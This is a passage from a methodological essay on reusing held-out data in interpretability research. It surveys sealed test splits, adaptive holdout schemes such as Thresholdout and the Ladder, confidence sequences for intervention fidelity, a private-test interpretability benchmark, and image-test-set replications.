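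None of the three main models passed. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the only clear effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue. Llama-3.2-3B had the strongest result, with erasing the direction producing 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction in all three draws the plan called for. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76% of it, so most of the effect didn't depend on having correct labels for which option the cue named. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares, so the control is not a perfect match.

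### What the seal caught and what the control caught

The scrambled-label control exposed the problem in Llama-3.2-3B, and it would have been just as informative on the development set. The sealed split did not help, because the effect also appeared on the sealed questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22% to 0.35%, and would probably have appeared again on more new questions. A researcher who sealed the split perfectly but used only the random direction as a control would have reported an effect specific to the cue.

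The sealed split was useful for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh ran after the other three. On the selection split, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.18%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.35%, and neither control had a clear effect. If the study had ended there, this would have looked like a finding. On the sealed split, however, the effect was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

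This is only one case, and it doesn't show that tuning inflated the earlier figure. The selection runs used samples of 60 questions, while the sealed run used 335, so the earlier figure may have been noisy. A larger sample without a seal might also have corrected it.

The fourth model then passed the full test with the other intervention, which replaced the component instead of erasing it. The effect was about 0.05% and clearly exceeded both controls in all three draws. However, Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. The replacement along the cue direction changed them about three times as much as the one along the scrambled-label direction, and about twelve times as much as the one along the random direction. A bigger change may have a bigger effect whatever it encodes. The plan set no limit on these sizes, so Eftekharizadeh left the pass on the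 record and reported the imbalance next to it. The result is also separate from the main claim, which is sensible because adding models after three failures extends the search.

### How often frozen choices survive

*How Far Can You Steer?* applies the same discipline to activation steering in four chat models and for seven behaviours, such as agreeing with the user too readily or refusing requests. The aim was to make each behaviour more common or less common, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, while keeping the accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit. Unlike Eftekharizadeh, the study chose each layer by how well steering worked there on validation data. Among the steering strengths that stayed within the accuracy limit, it then chose the one with the largest effect. It froze both choices and tested them on new questions. A frozen setting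 passed if it still clearly changed the behaviour and if the confidence interval for the accuracy loss on every benchmark stayed within the limit.

With a budget of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable setting, and 9 of the remaining 24 survived. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 survived, and with a budget of 5 points, 43 of 56 survived.

Almost all the failures at the 1-point budget came from accuracy, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour. Across all budgets, the average change in behaviour was 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the new questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, so choosing the best layer and strength barely inflated it. The accuracy limit was more vulnerable because the selection rule favours strong settings that only just meet it, and some of those will have met it by luck. The paper also notes that a 1-point budget is small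 relative to the statistical noise, so some settings may have failed because of wide confidence intervals rather than a real loss of accuracy.

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) sealed their test of an intervention on models that use tools. Such a model has to choose whether to call a tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. They targeted cases where the model called a tool but should have declined. When a detector flags a likely case, their method adds a vector to the model's activations. This may stop the tool call but still fail, because the model can switch to another wrong action.

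The researchers fixed the vectors, strengths, thresholds and ten conditions for success, then ran the test once on each of three models. For comparison, they generated 59 random vectors of matching size for each model. They recorded a hash of these vectors before opening the test split, so any later change could be detected.

| Model | Wrong tool calls | Calls stopped | Right action reached | Best random vector | Verdict |
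|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 52 | 38 (73% of those stopped) | 8 | Admitted |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 64 | 37 (58%) | 2 | Declined |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 27 | 17 (63%) | 0 | Declined |

In all three models, the chosen vector did better than every random one. Two of them still failed because the plan required the whole confidence interval for the share reaching the right action to lie above 50%. The intervals for their net gains also included zero. A fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not reach the intervention because the plan required at least 30 correct decisions of a certain kind for reference, and it had 29. Lowering that threshold to let the model through would have given the researchers one more choice to make after seeing the data.

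A pass-or-fail verdict gives little information about which parts of an explanation were right. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, instead wrote a scorecard of separate predictions. They studied a mistake in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation, either the determinant of a 4×4 matrix or an integration by parts, and does everything else correctly. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers that write the sign and kept 2,253 for testing.

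The researchers made six predictions with numerical pass marks for each of five models. They committed each model's plan to git, a system that records the history of files, before scoring any of that model's held-out cases. They predicted, for example, that subtracting a "minus" direction from certain late layers would turn wrong minus signs into plus signs. For Phi-4, they instead predicted that the same intervention would change almost nothing.

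| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 29 scored predictions, 23 held. One of the 23 was a steering test on Llama that the researchers added later and labelled exploratory; excluding it leaves 22 of 28. The prediction about Phi-4 was one of those that held, with the intervention changing the sign in only 6 of 145 cases. Without a written prediction, this result would have looked like an exception that the researchers had explained away afterwards.

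The total still depends on how the plans defined success. On integration by parts, Phi-4 wrote the sign late in the network in 92.2% of cases, below the 95% pass mark, but the prediction counted as confirmed because Phi-4's plan had specified in advance that a pooled rule would decide the verdict. Mistral also missed a pass mark on one of its two tasks, scoring 55.7% against a required 60%, and this counted as a near miss. A reversed pattern counted as a near miss for Gemma but a miss for Qwen. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the models in sequence and used what they learned from the early ones to set pass marks for the later ones. This is legitimate because each model had its own held-out cases, but it makes the later predictions easier to get right.

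### When the plan freezes a poor choice

Four of the six shortfalls came from Gemma, for which Agarwal and colleagues had frozen layers 55 and 58. They say the held-out data then showed that layers 58 and 60 had the strongest influence on the sign. They scored the frozen layers and accepted the near misses, but they also say they can use the better layers in the main text, where they report strong effects for those layers. On the strict view, those stronger figures are not held-out results, because the held-out cases helped to choose the layers. The paper also describes layers 58 and 60 as frozen on the earlier discovery data, which is inconsistent with the first account.

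Eftekharizadeh had a similar problem with the metric. The plan named the full text of the explanation as the main outcome. After registering the plan, but before reading any test result, Eftekharizadeh discovered that the intervention was too weak to change the text in most cases. For Qwen3-1.7B, about 97% of the measurements on the test split were exactly zero. The paper keeps the text as the official main outcome, reports that it was uninformative, and bases its conclusions on the first word's probabilities, which the plan also covered. Strengthening the intervention until the text changed would have been a new search.

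Li and Li found that a condition they had fixed in advance was weaker than it looked. It limited the share of all correct decisions that the intervention spoiled. For Qwen3-8B that share was 0 of 211, but the detector had fired on only six of those decisions, so the true rate of damage among decisions the intervention touches could be as high as 39%. They kept the original condition for the verdict and reported the stricter figure beside it. This seems the best compromise, since readers can see both the planned result and the reason to doubt it.

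### Wasted data and failed tests

One objection is that reading a set once is a poor use of expensive data. If the result is unclear, the researcher has used up the set and learned little. Li and Li's two declined models are examples. Li and Li calculate that if the true share reaching the right action is 58%, showing that it exceeds 50% takes 245 stopped tool calls. Qwen3-4B supplied 64, so the test set would have had to be nearly four times as large. Under the one-look rule, they can't keep adding cases until the whole interval is above 50%.

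Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, shows that a strict rule can also discard good results. Shan asked whether a change in activations that turns "next" into "previous" for numbers does the same for letters. For example, when the model is about to name the letter after i, the experimenter adds the difference in activations between "previous" and "next" measured on numbers. If the change transfers, the answer should move from j towards h. Shan listed 36 candidates in advance, varying the prompt wording, the pair of symbol sets and the pair of operations. To succeed, a candidate had to pass on a construction split and again on a sealed confirmation split.

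Five candidates passed construction, three passed confirmation, and only one passed both. Shan did not interpret the two that passed only confirmation any further, although one of them had a slightly lower p-value on the confirmation data than the one that passed both (0.000183 against 0.000198). Shan had fixed the list of 36 candidates beforehand, and the confirmation analysis corrected for testing all of them by multiplying the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35, and so on. Passing confirmation was therefore respectable evidence by itself. Requiring candidates to pass both gave extra protection against a fluke, but it also meant setting aside two results that may well be real.

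Defenders of the strict rule can reply that a set is still useful after it has been opened. Once the test is over, researchers can move its interventions into the development set and study them freely. Shan's two leftover candidates and the better layers for Gemma are good hypotheses for a later test, but researchers can't use the same interventions to test them.

Teams can also avoid opening the whole reserve at once. Eftekharizadeh calculated how many questions each test needed and set the sample sizes accordingly, and the largest run used 500 of the 1,616 sealed questions. A team could also divide its reserve into several sealed portions and write a new plan for each. But a test on a smaller portion is weaker, so the team may end up with several weak tests instead of one informative one.

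The best response to a failed test is to collect a fresh held-out set, which is much easier for neural networks than for cells. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, trained a model to predict what happens when parts of a network are disabled or altered, and tested it on interventions not carried out during fitting. The confirmatory test repeated the experiment with 30 new random seeds. As the number of paired interventions available for fitting rose from 4 to 56, the average error on the held-out ones fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. Tomaszewski also reported that another confirmatory hypothesis failed because the method couldn't reliably identify components that work in combination.

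Even for networks, fresh cases take work to obtain. Agarwal and colleagues could generate new matrix problems automatically, but they needed a bank of 4,050 problems for Gemma because it made so few sign errors. The objection still mostly holds for gene perturbations.

### Whether anyone can check the seal

In all these studies, the researchers who promised not to look at the held-out outcomes could have looked. Eftekharizadeh's questions and Li and Li's test cases come from public benchmarks, so they could not be locked away, and the safeguard is the researchers' promise.

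Software can partly enforce the promise to open the test set only once. Eftekharizadeh's software runs the test split only on an explicit command, does not rerun a random seed it has already completed, and blocks further test runs after the three planned seeds. This guards well against accidents and moments of weakness but offers little protection against dishonesty, because whoever wrote the software can change it.

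If a researcher publishes the hash of a plan, anyone can later confirm that the plan hasn't changed. Agarwal and colleagues' repository also preserves details that a tidier account might have left out. They withdrew one of Gemma's pass marks on the day they froze the plan, before any measurement, and the plan for Mistral still has "DRAFT" in its header. The repository's dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because git lets users set the date of a commit themselves. A copy filed with an outside registry is more convincing. Shan kept a private audit trail, and acknowledges that it was not a public registry and did not remove all of the researcher's freedom.

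Even a perfect timestamp shows only that the plan existed on a certain date, not that nobody had already run the test. Researchers who can generate their own interventions could rule out an earlier run by publishing the plan, then generating the test cases from a random number that did not exist when they published it, such as the result of a later lottery draw. Nobody could then have seen the outcomes in advance, and anyone could regenerate the same cases.

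Opening the set once doesn't protect readers if failed studies go unpublished. Suppose 20 teams each run one honest, sealed test of an effect that doesn't exist, with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average one team will pass, and if only that team publishes, readers will see what looks like a sound preregistered success. A public register of plans would at least show that the other 19 teams had planned tests. Where the data can be kept secret, an outside organiser can hold them and run the tests, so that readers don't have to trust the researchers to keep the set sealed. The organiser then has to decide how many scores each team may see.

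## The case for controlled reuse

An organiser who holds the data can limit how many scores each team sees, or how much each score reveals. Suppose a team submits 100 models and is told each time only that the model is no better than its last one. The team has learned very little about the held-out outcomes, so the hundredth answer is nearly as trustworthy as the first. Supporters of controlled reuse conclude that a held-out set can be used many times if the organiser limits how much information the scores reveal. Researchers can then learn from a failed test without collecting data from new interventions.

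### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the researcher and the held-out set. The researcher can study the development set freely but learns about the held-out set only from the algorithm's answers. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The algorithm works as follows.

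1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T. The result is the working threshold.
2. When the researcher submits a model, check the budget. If nothing is left, refuse to answer.
3. Score the model on the development set and on the held-out set, and take the difference.
4. Draw fresh noise of scale 4σ and add it to the working threshold for this comparison only.
5. If the scores differ by no more than that, return the development score. The budget stays the same.
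6. If they differ by more, return the held-out score plus noise of scale σ. Take one unit off the budget, and draw new noise for the working threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points, with no noise added to it, and the budget is 10. If a model scores 71% on the development set and 70% on the held-out set, the algorithm returns 71%. The researcher already knew that figure and learns only that the held-out score is close to it. If a model scores 84% and 69%, the gap exceeds the threshold, a sign that the development score is misleading. The algorithm then returns the held-out score with some noise added, such as 69.4%, and the budget falls to 9.

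Thresholdout defeats the voting trick, in which a researcher reverses the guessers that scored below half and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 interventions in each set, a guesser scores close to 50% on both the development and held-out sets, so Thresholdout returns the development score. Reversing guessers based on that score uses no information about the held-out outcomes. A vote among 1,000 guessers would then score about 60% on the development set and 50% on the held-out set. Because this gap exceeds the threshold, the researcher would get an answer near 50%.

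### Why noise helps

Without noise, a researcher could submit two models whose predictions differ on only one held-out intervention and, if both scores came from the held-out set, work out that intervention's outcome by comparing them. One outcome can change a score by at most 1/n, so noise much larger than 1/n hides it while barely affecting the score's usefulness. The threshold also needs noise, because otherwise the researcher could submit models close to it and learn about the held-out outcomes from which side each model fell on.

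Dwork and colleagues make this precise with differential privacy, a concept from research on protecting personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing any one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, which for small ε is a change of at most about ε × 100%. Thresholdout achieves ε = 2B/(σn), so more noise (σ), a smaller budget (B) or a larger held-out set (n) gives more protection. The protection extends to anything the researcher builds from the answers.

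Privacy prevents overfitting for a simple reason. Suppose we swap one held-out intervention for a new one drawn from the same population. If the swap hardly changes which model the researcher ends up with, that model must do about as well on the old intervention as on the new one. The same holds for every intervention in the set, so the model's held-out score must be close to its true pass rate p. When ε is no larger than the tolerated error τ, the formal result is

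Pr(|score − p| ≥ τ) ≤ 6 exp(−τ²n)

This bound is weaker than Hoeffding's inequality but has the same form, and it applies to models that the researcher designed after seeing earlier answers.

For a sequence of m submissions, the whole algorithm guarantees with probability 1 − β that every answer is within τ of the true rate, at least until B submissions have had development scores that missed the true rate by more than τ/2. The number of held-out interventions required grows only with the logarithm of m, but roughly with the square root of B when B is large. Overfitted submissions therefore add much more to the number required than other submissions do.

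Unlike an ordinary test set, a set of held-out interventions may contain genes that nobody perturbed in development, and most models will then score worse on it even without overfitting. Thresholdout would treat each gap between the training and held-out scores as overfitting and soon use up its budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the held-out score can be compared with any estimate of the true rate, not only the training score. An organiser could therefore set aside some genes not perturbed in the training data as a validation set, let researchers use it freely, and compare the held-out score with the validation score.

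### An experiment with nothing to find

To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 variables and a label of −1 or 1. The labels were random and unrelated to the variables, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

The simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in the training and held-out sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. The analyst then took the variables with the strongest training correlations and combined their signs into a classifier. With 500 variables, it scored over 63% on both sets. This agreement, which usually reassures researchers, was not evidence that the classifier would work on new data, because the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the variables.

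We can derive the 63%. By chance, a variable's correlation exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction about 16% of the time. It does so in the same direction in both sets for 2 × 0.16², or 5%, of the 10,000 variables, which is about 500. Those 500 have an average held-out correlation of about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. Adding up the 500 variables gives a total with an expected value of 7.6 in favour of the correct label and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time.

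When the analyst instead checked the correlations through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the held-out set. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because the algorithm returns the training score when it is within 4 points of the held-out score. In another experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly but truly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not prevent overfitting simply by withholding all useful information.

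The experiments used a different kind of noise and looser settings than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. With those values and a budget of 10, keeping 100 answers within 5 points at 95% confidence would take about 55 million held-out interventions.

### The Ladder

A competition organiser needs an accurate score only for the best model so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, therefore compares each new score with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

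Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and the published best is 62%. The researcher sees 62% whether a new model scores 62.6% or 55%, but sees 64% if it scores 64.3%. Since the researcher can't see how close a model came to beating the published best by a full step, they can't pick out the guessers that were slightly lucky.

Like the argument about 2ᵏ possible votes, the proof counts possible histories. With a step of 1 point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many models the team submits. The dates and sizes of those rises therefore record all the feedback the team receives. Blum and Hardt show that the largest error in the published best score grows no faster than about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions. When the organiser publishes every score, the error can grow as √(k/n). They also prove that no method can improve on √(ln k/n), even if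 the models are fixed in advance.

The step size is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. This version compares the new model with the previous best case by case, takes the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. If the two models make almost the same mistakes, s is small and the Ladder can detect a small improvement. The rule corresponds roughly to a significance test at the 15% level, but Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the test assumes independence, which adaptive submissions don't have.

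They attacked this version with a vote tailored to it, which combined only the random models that had improved the published score. The Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the best of the same number of random models. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality competition on the contest site Kaggle. The rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's own, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. However, the teams had overfitted very little in the original competition, so the replay suggests only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

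A team can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the held-out data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, which removes the need to know who owns each account.

### Answering only pass or fail

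Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, limit feedback from the held-out set even more strictly. The researcher explores the development set, proposes a hypothesis, and learns only whether it passed on the held-out set. If it failed, the researcher can go back to the development set and propose another. The process stops after one or a few hypotheses have passed.

Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the researcher's next move depends on the development data and a string of failures, neither of which carries information about which held-out interventions the organiser drew. The researcher could in principle write down the whole sequence of proposals before the organiser draws the set. The union bound for models fixed in advance therefore applies, and the possible error grows only as √(ln k/n).

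Nakkiran and Błasiok present this as an alternative to preregistration, since the researcher needs to fix only the rule for passing in advance. They admit that a researcher could get the same protection by assuming each hypothesis will fail, listing what they would try next, and testing the whole list together. But when each idea takes months of work, researchers won't develop twenty of them before finding out whether the first was right.

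The researcher needs to show restraint after a success, because later proposals can depend on when earlier hypotheses passed, so each further pass adds possible histories. The method also gives no usable score, so Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another small held-out set to measure the hypotheses that pass. They suggest that journals could hold the data and send authors a single yes or no.

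Thresholdout can handle many submissions if few of them overfit, while a pass-or-fail rule can handle many hypotheses if few of them are good. Most ideas fail in exploratory work on explanations of networks or on gene effects, so pass-or-fail answers seem the better fit there.

### The cost of a fresh set every round

One alternative to all these schemes is to draw a new held-out set for every model. Hubis and colleagues give the total sample size needed for k rounds as k ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is now the tolerated error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The table compares this sample size with the bounds for the other schemes, given a tolerated error of 5 points and a 5% chance of exceeding it.

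| Scheme | 100 models | 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| All models fixed in advance, one set | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| Fresh set for every model | 166,000 | 26 million |
| Ladder, with the best step size | 283,000 | 411,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of 10 | 55 million | 84 million |

The schemes offer different guarantees. The Ladder's figure covers only the best published score, while the pass-or-fail figure guarantees that a passing model's true score is no more than 5 points below the pass mark. Going by what has been proved about them, the two more elaborate methods, the Ladder and Thresholdout, need more data than fresh sets would at 100 models. At 10,000 models the Ladder needs far less data than fresh sets, but Thresholdout doesn't need less until around 32,000.

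These are worst-case guarantees, and both algorithms worked in simulations with far less data. Hubis and colleagues say their system, which shows developers one of five signals about overfitting, can need about a tenth as many test cases as fresh sets would. But a laboratory with a thousand gene perturbations can't rely on the proofs for either the Ladder or Thresholdout. It could nearly meet the requirement for pass-or-fail answers if it could treat its perturbations as independent draws.

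### Watching a result as it comes in

Interpretability researchers can often draw fresh interventions easily, so they may be tempted to fix an explanation, run interchange interventions one after another, and stop when the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) looks convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is then unreliable, even though the explanation never changes, because its 5% chance of error applies to a single planned look. A researcher who keeps looking can stop when the IIA happens to be high by chance.

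Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, lets researchers check their results repeatedly as they come in. Once the researcher has declared the score and its distributions of inputs and interventions, the method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one after each intervention. There is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time and for any reason.

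The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all the possible looks. The interval after n interventions gets a share of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 0.05 over all n ≥ 1. Putting each share into Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error for that interval. After 1,000 interventions the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single planned look.

A second version shrinks the intervals by treating the test as a series of bets. For every possible average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next scores will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval after n interventions contains every m whose gambler has not reached $20. When the scores hardly vary, gamblers betting against wrong values of m reach $20 quickly, so the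 interval narrows much faster than it would under Hoeffding's inequality.

Li and Li could have kept adding cases to their two inconclusive tests if they had planned to use a confidence sequence and had a supply of new cases.

### Chasing failures without changing the claim

Once some interventions fail, a researcher will want to try more like them. If the researcher then averages all the results, the score will reflect an unusually difficult mix of interventions. Asiaee corrects for this with weights. At each step, the method draws an intervention from the declared distribution with probability 1 − α, and from one the researcher chooses with probability α. It then multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution, divided by its probability under the mixture.

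For example, suppose a troublesome kind of swap makes up 1% of the declared distribution, α is 0.3, and the researcher's own distribution contains only that kind. Troublesome swaps will then make up about 31% of the draws, each with a weight of 0.033, while every other draw has a weight of 1.43. On average, the weights bring the troublesome swaps back to 1% of the total, although the researcher sees about 31 times as many of them. Since no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), no single result can dominate the average. The researcher must choose each distribution before seeing the next score, but may use all earlier scores to choose it.

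In Asiaee's tests, a sampler that learned from earlier failures took longer to reach a verdict than one that drew from the declared distribution. Over five runs, the first needed a median of 118 interventions to show that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 0.70, while the second needed 88. The medians for showing that a good explanation's fidelity exceeded 0.90 were 3,800 and 1,217. Seeking out failures may still help a researcher understand what goes wrong.

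### Results on MNIST and GPT-2 Small

Asiaee's first experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. Asiaee made smaller versions by reducing the network's second hidden layer from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256, using four methods of choosing or merging units. The experiment measured how often each version agreed with the original when both underwent the same swaps between images.

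When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no reduced version reached a fidelity of 0.90. The best, which kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, had an estimated fidelity of 0.689. When the chance was 10%, the same version had a fidelity of 0.990. The betting method needed 64 interventions to establish that this fidelity exceeded 0.90, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,141.

| Reduced network, 10% swaps | Fidelity | Claim | Betting | Hoeffding |
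|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most variable units | 0.990 | at least 0.90 | 64 | 1,141 |
| 256 most variable units | 0.990 | at least 0.95 | 252 | 6,888 |
| 256 units, others merged in | 0.984 | at least 0.90 | 93 | 1,219 |
| 256 units, others merged in | 0.984 | at least 0.95 | 342 | 9,849 |

The second experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified a small part of the network, called a circuit, that seems to do this task. It consists of attention heads, which move information between words. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted sentence, replaced the chosen heads' activations with those from the original sentence, and measured how much of the preference for the correct name came back.

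Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's normal behaviour on average. After 2,000 prompts, the margin of error was about 7 points with the Hoeffding method and half a point with betting. With betting, the 13-head circuit passed the 90% mark after 102 prompts and the 95% mark after 357. With the Hoeffding method, it passed the 90% mark after 1,875 prompts, and the 95% mark was still undecided at 2,000. Any recovery above 100% counts as 100%, so the scores can't show whether a circuit overshoots the model's normal behaviour.

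Asiaee also tested the main guarantee directly, with 500 runs for each setting. In some runs, Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 interventions and stopped the first time it excluded a chosen value. Even then, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as they should.

### What a confidence sequence covers

The guarantee applies when a researcher monitors one fixed claim while drawing fresh interventions. It does not by itself apply when a researcher scores one model after another on a fixed set, because the models can then depend on the outcomes used to score them, and no method of calculating the interval removes that dependence.

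Asiaee acknowledges this limit. If a researcher scans K circuits and reports the best, the uncorrected intervals are too optimistic. The simplest correction, giving each circuit 1/K of the allowed error, is enough when the list of circuits is fixed beforehand. If the researcher changes the alignment map after seeing some results, the new map needs its own declared test on new draws.

Collecting more data is often practical for neural networks, since a few hundred more runs may be enough to answer the question. A biologist with a finished dataset can't collect more, and so gets much less from a confidence sequence. The method also can't establish whether IIA or recovery was the right thing to measure.

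### A benchmark with a private test set

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is a shared test for methods that explain language models. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests alignment maps for variables such as the carried 1 in an addition. The benchmark uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

Every base input comes with fixed source inputs, called counterfactual inputs in the benchmark, so researchers can't improve a score by choosing convenient swaps. The choice of source input affects what the test measures. A source sentence that replaces a name with a random one tests whether the model picks the right person over a stranger, while one that exchanges the two people already in the sentence tests whether the model can tell them apart.

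| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object ("Mary" or "John") | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| School science, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

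The alignment track also has a task about the country, continent and language of cities, with 100,000 training examples, 16,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Researchers can use the public test set for quick experiments, but only the organisers can run a method on the private one. The colour task has 50 private questions, so Hoeffding's margin is 19 points even for a single submission, which is too wide to tell good methods apart.

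For the task about names, the private set uses names and objects that appear in none of the public data. It therefore tests for overfitting and also for whether an explanation carries over to new names, which alignment maps can fail to do.

Some of the published figures still involve selection. For each alignment method, Mueller and colleagues report both the average score across layers and the score at the best layer. For one variable in Llama's answers to the colour questions, the best method averaged 77% and reached 91% at its best layer. Most of that gap probably reflects real differences between layers, but the best-layer figure is the highest of many scores, so it includes some luck.

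### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited teams to compete on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on the private test sets. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two alignment methods.

One circuit method averaged the scores of four existing methods. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, it scored 2.43 on a measure of how well circuits of various sizes preserve the model's performance. A strong, fast baseline scored 1.85, and a much slower one that tests every connection separately scored 2.30. Another team's method produced circuits that matched the full model's behaviour very closely on most tasks, but on Llama's colour questions their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for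 the best baseline.

The new alignment methods added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. On the city task in Llama, the simpler one raised average IIA from 58% to 70% for country, from 75% to 84% for continent and from 63% to 72% for language. It did no better than the original method at finding the carried 1, scoring 53% against 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can produce a variable that the network doesn't use. A private test set doesn't rule this out, because such a map may work on new examples too.

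The benchmark keeps its private data secret, but it doesn't limit the information it releases the way Thresholdout or the Ladder does. Its published rules set no limit on the number of submissions, and the leaderboard shows a numerical score for each one. A determined team could therefore adapt its submissions to the private set. This would be harder than in an ordinary competition, because a team submits a circuit or an alignment map and can't simply reverse its answers to chosen questions. There has also been little opportunity for such adaptation, since only ten methods were entered in the shared task.

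Nobody seems to have compared public and private scores on the benchmark. The shared task reported only private scores, and its baseline figures are the same as the original paper's, so they aren't a second measurement. The organisers could make the comparison with little work by running the existing submissions on the public test sets. A gap on the names task could come from the unfamiliar names as well as from overfitting, so the arithmetic and science questions would be a clearer test of overfitting.

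## The case that reuse does little harm in practice

Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers have scored models on test sets that thousands of people had reused for years, then scored the same models on data nobody had used before. They found far less overfitting than the theory allows. If interventions behave the same way, a rule against reuse mostly slows researchers down.

### Rebuilding two famous test sets

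CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers used for almost a decade to compare image-recognition models. Many tuned their models directly on the test images. To measure how much harm this did, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew the images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

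Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true rate on old-style images) + (true rate on old-style images − true rate on new-style images) + (true rate on new-style images − new score)

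The first part is the damage from reuse, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error accounts for at most about 1 point, at 95% confidence.

One model's scores can't show whether its accuracy dropped because the old test images had been reused or because the new ones were harder, but comparing many models can help. The better models, which were mostly newer, lost less accuracy on the new images. If reuse explained the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen more earlier results and had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, a loss of 14 points, while a model that scored 80% would lose only 11. The ranking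 of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues therefore blamed the difficulty of the new images. To see how much the choice of images could matter, they made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. Each set used a different rule for how often paid workers had to agree that an image showed its class. The researchers checked the labels by hand in all three.

| New ImageNet set | Average agreement among workers | Average change in accuracy |
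|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Images with the highest agreement | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

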